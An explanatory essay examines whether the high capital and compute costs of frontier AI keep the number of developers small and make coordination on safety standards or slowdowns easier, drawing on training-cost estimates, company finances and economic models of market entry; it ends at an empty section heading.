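# How capital and compute costs affect the number of AI developers and their ability to coordinate

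## The argument from high costs to few developers to easier coordination

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few organisations do this. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), tracks the computing capacity of five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Frontier models take more money, specialist staff and chips than most companies or universities can find. Many writers on AI policy infer that a small group of developers should find it easier than a large one to agree on safety rules, or even on a slower pace of development.

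*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of four of the five companies (all but Meta) backed slower development within nine hours of one another. Having so few developers probably helped, since four statements covered most of the frontier. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the field was just as small earlier that summer, when Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, was still staying out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown. By September members of Congress were demanding action, and the companies had reason to move before Congress did. Stating support for a slowdown is also much easier than actually slowing down.

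Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the reasoning about small numbers most plainly. From the growth in training costs they concluded that only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford the frontier, and they added that having few key players "could make it easier for them to coordinate on responsible AI development". Their evidence concerns costs. The step to coordination is a remark in the discussion, and a worry about weak public oversight follows it directly. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

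1. Frontier AI needs very large spending, rare skill and scarce chips.
2. For that reason, few organisations can build it.
3. Few organisations can coordinate more easily than many.
4. These conditions will last long enough to matter.

The conclusion needs all four, so a reader can grant that frontier AI is enormously expensive and still get off at any later step.

### How developers make a model

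Work on a new model starts with experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to learn which designs and data work, have existing models write synthetic data for the new one to learn from, and train some models that the company never releases. The final training run then produces the released model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts its training data well. Further training makes the model useful, for instance by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. Cost estimates usually count this stage as part of the final run. Serving users, called inference, also takes chips for every answer. It has recently needed more of them because some models spend extra computation on intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes large gains from this approach.

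Experiments cost more than the final training run they lead to. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took roughly 10 to 23 per cent of research computing budgets at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest was spent on finding out what works, and a follower who learns this from the leader can skip much of the search. If followers do so, they should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

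Compute means the computing work that chips do to train, test or run models, and by extension the chips themselves. Researchers measure the compute used in a single training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On Denain and Wu's figures for chip speed, 10,000 top-end Nvidia chips of the 2023 generation, working at about a third of their peak rate, would take around five weeks to perform that many. Analysts measure a company's whole stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Data centres are more often described by their electrical power. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

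Developers can also acquire capabilities from one another without repeating the original work. In an open-weights release, a developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model. In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require the leader's consent. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of gathering more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

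### What would make each premise false

The premise that costs are high would fail if somebody reached the frontier cheaply, either with a method that needed far fewer chips or with AI that did the work of scarce researchers. But spending so far suggests that the frontier is still expensive to reach. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets have waited months or years for large orders of compute.

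High cost does not by itself keep a field small, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) infers from the heavy demands of frontier development that there are only a handful of companies, which follows only if investors decline to fund more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, and a well-funded newcomer could do the same. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, still listed xAI among the newcomers to frontier training, and it is now one of Epoch AI's five. There are chips for others too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, while the five developers together used about 6 million at the end of 2025.

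The premise about coordination would be false if small groups of AI developers raced as hard as large ones. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled the smallest possible group, two firms that earn more as their AI improves and share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but restraint is. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So restraint may not arise by itself even with only two developers. But the model can't test the premise, which compares few developers with many, because it includes only two firms.

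*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) disputes the premise that there are few developers. It counts universities, nations and open-source communities alongside companies, and describes a large and growing group in which coordination is inherently hard. The strength of this objection depends on who must take part in an agreement, since a university that cannot train a frontier model does not need to sign a limit on training them.

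The premise about time fails if outsiders, meaning capable developers who have not joined an agreement, catch up before the agreement has done any good. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his own institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is less than the extra year or two that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes a slowdown would give developers to make models safe in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei also accepts that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Bellamy opposes a freeze because it would keep his institute six months behind, and developers in that position have a commercial reason to stay outside an agreement.

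### Three things that coordination can mean

Developers coordinate when they adjust what they do in light of a shared understanding, and some forms of coordination require them to give up much more than others. They can share safety information, for example by warning rivals about an accident or a newly found flaw. A company that gives such a warning may be embarrassed, but it loses little of its commercial position. Developers can also adopt common standards, testing their models in the same way and admitting outside auditors. This takes staff and money, but a company that meets the standards can then develop its models as fast as it likes. Finally, developers can agree to improve their models more slowly than they could.

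The parties give up the most under a speed limit because it restricts what they compete on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes the incentive to go faster. A developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Suppose there are three equal developers and one moves compute into capability research. It gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner and better odds of leading the market. The extra speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but the developer counts only its own third of that added danger. All three therefore choose to go faster than they would jointly. If one slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and it loses ground.

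Common standards leave this incentive in place. Gan's scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when every developer goes at full speed. Raising every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute lowers the chance to 53.6 per cent, while a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and the results are not forecasts. The size of the gap still matters when companies present audits as a substitute for slowing down.

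Speed is also harder to check than safety testing, because an auditor can repeat a safety test but a company may keep its best model private for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer new capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

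The spending that keeps the number of AI developers small also makes it more expensive for them to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Investors priced those commitments on the expectation of fast growth. A company with bills that large may find it easy to adopt a testing standard but nearly impossible to forgo a year of progress. This financial pressure counts against the premise that a few developers can coordinate more easily than many.

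The companies' actions so far fit this ordering. In July 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed on having third parties test AI systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That same month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the call for a slower pace, Semafor reported. Two months later Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Agreement on testing among a few companies is therefore weak evidence that they could agree to slow down.

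### Two ways to count developers

There are two ways to count the organisations that can build advanced AI, and people often confuse them when arguing about coordination. One is to count the developers at the frontier, meaning those that keep up with the best models as these improve. The other is to count the developers that can reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model of early 2025. A developer can pass the fixed level and still fall further behind the frontier every year.

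Kumar and Manning forecast something close to both. They projected how many models would exceed a fixed amount of training compute, and how many would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecasts, made in April 2025, were these:

| Year | All models so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 14 |
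| 2026 | 77 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 15 |

The middle column is a running total, which exaggerates the contrast. Taken year by year, the medians imply about 22 new models above the fixed threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier barely changes. The ranges around these figures are wide (7 to 35 models near the frontier in 2028), and the figures count models, of which one company may release several. They also hold compute fixed, not capability. As methods improve, a given capability needs less compute, so the number of developers able to reach it should grow faster than the table suggests. Heim and Pilz explain in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs let more groups reproduce what already exists, but the biggest investors use the same savings to push further ahead, so the number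 of developers at the frontier need not grow in the same way.

Kumar and Manning's method also gives a rough ceiling on the number of developers at the frontier. If the year's largest run takes half of all the compute used to train released models, at most two developers can manage a run of that size, whereas a share of one twentieth would allow up to twenty. In their data the largest run's share fell from 46 per cent in 2020 to about 10 per cent in 2024, so the ceiling rose from two to ten even as the cost of a frontier model rose sharply. The number of developers is limited by the cost of a frontier run relative to the industry's total spending, and the absolute cost is a poor guide to that ratio.

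Which developers need to coordinate depends on the aim. To slow the frontier, agreement among the developers at the frontier may be enough. To keep a particular ability, such as giving detailed help with a biological weapon, away from careless people, every developer that can reach that level has to take precautions, and the number of such developers keeps growing. The "sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is closer to this larger group, and the essay proposes legislation.

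A slowdown also changes the relation between the counts. The frontier normally advances as followers try to reach it, but if the leaders stop, it becomes a fixed level like any other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, where the follower advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader. The follower has less to pick up as the gap narrows, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret push needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In one worked example, cooperation can last just under 19 months. The longer a small group pauses, the more developers outside it will be able to match its models.

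## What it costs to build a frontier model

Published costs for a single model can differ by a factor of ten or more. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in chips and electricity, and that the hardware for that run cost $800 million to buy. The first figure is much lower because the hardware still had most of its useful life left after the run and could be used for other work. But a developer needs access to all of that hardware at once to train a model of that size.

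### Four ways of counting

The $40 million is an amortised cost. Analysts arrive at such a figure by spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and charging the run for the part it used up. Cottier and colleagues started from the price of a chip, including its share of the servers and networking, and marked it down for its age when training began. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. On the trend they used, a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. Their formula comes to this:

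amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run starts. It is a little higher than the 28 per cent lost over the whole year because the loss slows as the chip's value falls. Electricity is an additional cost.

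A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. The widely quoted training cost of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was calculated this way and covers only the final run. In Cottier and colleagues' data, rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average as amortisation did. Rental prices probably overstate what large developers pay, since most own their chips or negotiate private rates.

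The purchase price of the whole cluster of linked chips used for a training run was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost. The purchase price is the better guide to how much capital a newcomer needs, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model earns back what it cost.

Total development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts and the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues estimated this total for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of it, staff 29 to 49 per cent (including equity) and electricity only 2 to 6 per cent. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, assuming that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. Newer company accounts suggest a much larger multiple, although they cover all kinds of research, not just the work on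 one model.

### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental or purchase prices instead gave a factor of about 2.5. The rate rose to roughly 3 when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, which Google doesn't sell and whose cost they had to infer. Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

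With weeks to go, no publicly known training run has reached that figure. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the record training cost from Epoch AI's database and adjusts it for inflation, puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times. A year earlier, the record was ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, when the trend line was at around $310 million. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

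The public record may be missing some expensive training runs, because developers don't have to disclose them. Even the Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of that, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. A billion-dollar run is therefore plausible by now, but the accounts can't confirm one, because the money may have been split among several runs.

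Trend lines have not reliably predicted the cost of individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate than the 2024 paper, with training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. This is roughly what one would expect if training compute grows fivefold each year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance. Starting from GPT-4, that rate would have produced a billion-dollar run in late 2025, but no known run matches that projection. People in the industry have also overestimated costs. In April 2024, Dario Amodei said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. At OpenAI, at least, all of the year's final runs together cost about half that.

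### What a follower can skip

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work on the company's 2024 spending. Denain and Wu could extend the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. The listing documents don't show how much went to final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it by dividing the FLOP used to train each model by the speed of the chips. They assumed that the main stage of training ran at 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed, and priced the resulting chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research before a model comes out.

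| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's figure covers the compute it bought from outside suppliers and excludes research on its own machines.

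If a follower could skip all the exploratory work, it would save up to 90 per cent of the leader's research compute, based on OpenAI's split between exploration and final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai saved far less this way. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute. More expensive final runs account for a factor of about 15, and higher spending on other research relative to those runs accounts for only about 2.4. For Z.ai, the factors are about 18 and 1.3. Both followers spent less mainly because they trained much cheaper models. Copying may have contributed to this if learning from a stronger model let them reach a given quality with a smaller run, but the companies' accounts don't show how much of the saving, if any, came from copying.

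A newcomer aiming for the frontier can't save on the final training run this way. Even if it knows exactly what to do, it may still need a cluster as large as the leader's.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, for which Epoch AI estimates 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The inputs are a mixture of estimates and assumptions:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
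|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Assumption |
| Run length | 2,460 hours, or about 102 days | Set so that the chip-hours match Grok 4's |
| Price per chip, with its share of servers, network and building | $50,000 | Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for a data centre of about 700,000 H100-equivalents |
| Useful life | 3 years, or 26,280 hours | Assumption, close to the loss of value in Cottier and colleagues' formula |
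| Electricity | 310 gigawatt-hours at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, with a price from within its range |

Dividing $50,000 by 26,280 hours gives $1.90 per chip-hour. At that rate, 246 million chip-hours cost $468 million. Electricity adds $40 million, bringing the amortised cost to about $508 million. Epoch AI estimates $490 million for Grok 4, and gets the same result from rental prices of around $2 an hour. At least for this model, the costs of owning and renting chips therefore no longer differ by the factor of two that Cottier and colleagues found on average.

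Before training starts, the developer has to pay 100,000 × $50,000, or $5 billion, which is ten times the amortised cost of the run. The amortised cost assumes a lifetime of three years, which is too short for the building, since it will outlast the chips. If the hardware lasts five years, the amortised cost falls to about $320 million, but the upfront cost is still $5 billion.

A leader needs more than one such cluster. If the final training run uses a tenth of a year's research compute, roughly as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole year's research compute costs about $5 billion. One cluster supplies around $1.8 billion worth of compute a year, so the leader needs nearly three, which would cost about $14 billion to buy. A follower that could copy everything would need only one cluster, for three and a half months. If it bought its chips, it would need almost two thirds less capital than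 the leader.

Renting for a few months would be far cheaper still, at about $500 million, but the follower would own nothing afterwards, and suppliers seldom rent out this much capacity for such a short time. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years, Tom's Hardware reports, and Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI is more flexible because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. At full delivery, that deal costs about $3.1 billion a month. A developer that rents avoids paying the purchase price at the start but usually has to commit to payments that cover much of it.

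### What the leading companies spend and earn

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is selling access to their models, offer the clearest view of frontier spending. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's come from the revised prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's come from investor documents that a Wall Street Journal reporter saw, as described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

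| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.56 billion | about two thirds of the new figure |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Operating result in the previous quarter | profit of $0.97 billion | loss of $10.1 billion (adjusted) |

The losses aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI adjusts its figure and Anthropic doesn't, but accounting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI's costs for the quarter were about $21 billion, more than twice its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.29 billion, but most of its net losses this year come from changes in the accounting value of notes that investors can convert into shares.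 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that these notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and that accounting rules record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the quarter, enough for about twenty training runs like Grok 4's. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, only $2.38 billion went to serving customers, who paid it $16.29 billion. At least two thirds of the compute spending went to training, research and internal use.

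Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI can draw on the money of the larger companies they belong to. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The expense is straining even very rich companies. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that trail the frontier have much less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI.

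### Why raising money is the harder test

Many large companies and most governments could afford a training run costing half a billion dollars, but few could persuade investors to fund far more spending than that, for years, before knowing whether it will be profitable. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses* reports that Anthropic set out in November to raise up to $64.35 billion more by selling shares to the public.

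Much of the need for capital comes from the timing of the spending. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months before it wants to use it, so it has to make commitments based on revenue it doesn't yet have. Those commitments now total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and around $70 billion is due within twelve months. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Booking too little compute is also expensive. When demand exceeded its supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

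Anthropic has spent very little of the money it raised on training models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still in hand. The cash seems to matter mostly because it reassures suppliers. Those who build data centres for a customer want to know that it can still pay in five years, and a newcomer with only enough money for one training run can't assure them of that.

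Money may not currently be the tightest limit on the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's computing systems and data centres. Anthropic had announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google chips because Anthropic promised to lease more than a gigawatt of them for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support to loans for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, and Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute.

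In the same deal, lenders asked for 8.5 per cent interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the debt it did. The rate was higher partly because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. Even so, the deal was for a company that already had billions of dollars in revenue. A newcomer without customers would need a supplier willing to guarantee its debt, or a wealthy parent company. Suppliers have a reason to help, because every additional developer buys chips.

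Raising money once is not enough to stay at the frontier. If training costs keep growing at 3.5 times a year, a developer that can just afford this year's largest run will need more than twelve times as much for the equivalent run two years later. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believed the returns would justify it. Anthropic has given investors some reason to believe this, as its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Still, Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could be unable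 to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

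## How high fixed costs limit the number of developers

Anthropic can afford its compute bills because its customers pay it more than the compute costs. A company in a much smaller market couldn't sustain the same spending, even with equally good technology. The number of developers that can survive therefore depends on costs relative to sales, and rising costs don't necessarily reduce that number if sales rise as fast.

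### A formula for the number of firms

Economists often estimate how many firms a market can hold by assuming free entry, meaning that new firms enter as long as they expect to earn back the fixed cost of competing. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of university lecture notes, makes this estimate for firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to supply. The model goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. It suits AI in at least one respect, because developers book chips a year or more ahead and then sell the services those chips can support.

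Call the size of the market S and the total quantity supplied X. The price falls as supply grows:

p = 1 − X/S

To keep the algebra short, assume that serving a customer costs nothing. A firm that supplies a quantity x then earns x(1 − X/S) before paying its fixed cost. Supplying more brings in extra sales but lowers the price of everything the firm sells. The two effects balance when

1 − X/S − x/S = 0

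With n identical firms, X equals nx, so each firm supplies S/(n + 1) at a price of 1/(n + 1). Its profit before the fixed cost is the product of the two, S/(n + 1)². Firms stop entering when that profit has fallen to the fixed cost, F, which gives

n + 1 = √(S/F)

| Case | S/F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36 | 5 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 9 | 2 |
| Market quadruples | 144 | 11 |
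| Both quadruple | 36 | 5 |

The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each entrant takes some of the sales and pushes down the price. A market must be 3.4 times as large to support ten firms instead of five. In 1991, the economists Bresnahan and Reiss found the same pattern in data on real markets.

Firms can still duplicate one another's work when fixed costs are high. In an example from the lecture notes, S/F is 64 and seven firms enter, although three would be best for society. The extra four enter because an entrant gets much of its earnings by taking sales from rivals.

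The number of developers a market can support also depends on how hard they compete on price. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, describes the extreme case, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of serving customers. No firm can then earn back its fixed costs, so the market can support only one. A price war among AI developers therefore makes it harder for all of them to survive, even if it looks like a sign of a healthy, crowded field.

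### Why a larger market need not hold more firms

The formula treats the fixed cost as given, like the price of the smallest workable factory, but AI developers choose how much to spend on a better model. The economist John Sutton, who studied industries where firms compete through research or advertising, called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm that leaves the market can't get the money back, and endogenous because the firm chooses the amount in response to the market. A better product wins more sales in a larger market, so every firm has a reason to spend more as the market grows. Cost and market size then grow together, as in the last row of the table, even if nothing outside the market raises costs.

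Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, sets out a simple version. Suppose the price is fixed and the industry as a whole earns M after the cost of serving customers. Each firm spends an amount A on attracting buyers, and its share of the market is its own A^γ divided by the sum of everyone's. The number γ measures how strongly buyers respond to the spending. When all firms are alike, each does best by spending

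A = γM(n − 1)/n²

Spending is proportional to M, so it quadruples when the market does. In a very large market any other cost of entry is trivial by comparison, and firms enter until this spending uses up all of a firm's earnings, M/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = γ/(γ − 1)

The maximum number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. It is 11 if γ is 1.1, five if γ is 1.25, three if γ is 1.5 and two if γ is 2. If γ is 1 or less, buyers respond too weakly to create a limit, and the number of firms keeps growing with the market.

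The more readily customers switch to the better product, the fewer firms the market can support. In a related model, Ford and Stern (2011, *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*) found that as the market grows, the number of firms first rises, then slowly falls once firms begin to compete on quality. In their example, the number peaks at about three. Customers still gain after the peak, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

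Supermarkets are a well-studied example of high fixed costs limiting the number of firms. Chains compete by offering more variety in every store, which takes heavy investment in distribution. The economist Paul Ellickson compared 51 regional markets and found that four to six firms made most of the sales, regardless of the market's size.

### Whether AI fits Sutton's theory

Sheldon explains that heavy spending on research keeps the number of firms small only if it improves the product in ways that buyers will pay for, and if success in one line of products wins customers in others. An industry split into separate specialities can spend a great deal on research and still have many firms.

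AI seems to meet the condition on spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 36 per cent of its revenue on compute for training, research and internal use, not counting researchers' pay. Sheldon puts total research spending at 10.5 per cent of sales in the American drug industry in the late 1990s, and 71.4 per cent in biotechnology. Companies would be unlikely to keep spending at such rates if buyers didn't care about the results.

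Developers sell one general model for writing, programming, research and much else, so improving it for programmers often improves it for lawyers too. A specialist might still survive in some niches, such as models small enough to run on a phone, without matching the leaders' budgets.

One can also check whether spending has grown in step with the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was worth just $3 billion in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic alone earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, which is 36 times as much. What the free-entry formula makes of this depends on which cost one puts into it:

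| What counts as the fixed cost | Growth since 2023 | Firms, starting from five |
|---|---|---|
| The most expensive known training run | about 10 times | 10 |
| OpenAI's yearly compute spending | about 30 times | 5 |
| Anthropic's yearly compute spending | about 90 times | 2 |

The growth figure for OpenAI assumes that its spending tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates. All three measures are imperfect. The cost of a single run excludes experiments, while the compute bills include the cost of serving customers, which isn't fixed. Anthropic was also catching up from a small base. OpenAI was already the leader in 2023, so its spending is probably the best guide to the cost of staying in front. That spending has grown at nearly the same pace as the market, as Sutton's theory would predict.

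AI therefore fits the theory reasonably well. But the theory only sets an upper limit on the number of firms, and that limit depends on γ, which would have to be measured for AI, so the theory gives no reason to expect two developers rather than six.

### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

Vipra and Korinek made a stronger claim in 2023 than in their 2024 paper. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) Training is expensive but each answer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so one company can serve both kinds of customer for less than two specialists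 could. Companies that started early had also secured much of the available data, chips and staff.

They expected the market behind the frontier to be different because older chips are easier to get, more engineers have the necessary skills, and models can be smaller. They thought computing costs in 2023 were too low to keep newcomers out for long at the level of performance already reached, and that the serious barrier was to building better models.

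China's AI companies illustrate how a smaller market can support more firms if each spends less. The six leading companies earn, on average, about a thirtieth as much from AI as OpenAI or Anthropic, too little to pay for research on OpenAI's scale. MiniMax's research compute budget was smaller than OpenAI's by a similar factor.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that competition authorities should keep the market open to newcomers, above all by watching for companies that use their power over AI models to take over the businesses built on those models, or that sell below cost to drive out rivals. They expected competition to do little to restrain the leading companies, so they thought governments might also have to regulate those companies somewhat like electricity companies, with standards for safety and reliability, equal access for customers and perhaps limits on prices. They saw less need for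 competition policy for models behind the frontier.

When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, in November 2024, they said the market had changed greatly. Sixteen developers had models that users preferred to the original GPT-4, and competition among the leaders was fierce. Korinek and Vipra still held that rising costs were rapidly reducing the number of firms that a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it or costs would grow faster. This argument matches the free-entry formula and is a much weaker claim than that the market tends toward monopoly.

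Korinek and Vipra also compared AI with earlier digital platforms, such as social networks, where one or two companies eventually took nearly the whole market. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little from other people using it, except that their conversations may help to train later versions. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, by the economist Joshua Gans, treats training data, the data customers feed into a model and the predictions sold to them as three connected markets. Korinek and Vipra cite his finding as a reason the advantage from user data may not last: learning from data can favour a firm that is behind if the benefit of additional data shrinks quickly enough. They worried more that a leader could use its best model to speed up its own research.

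Several of the remedies in the 2024 paper would make it easier to catch up with the leaders, including sharing data, requiring developers to disclose research results and giving outsiders prompt access to the leaders' best tools. Korinek and Vipra attach safety caveats to the disclosure of research. These measures are meant to keep the field from becoming small, which is a further reason for doubt for anyone who hopes that a small field will make coordination easier.

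### How many developers are at the frontier

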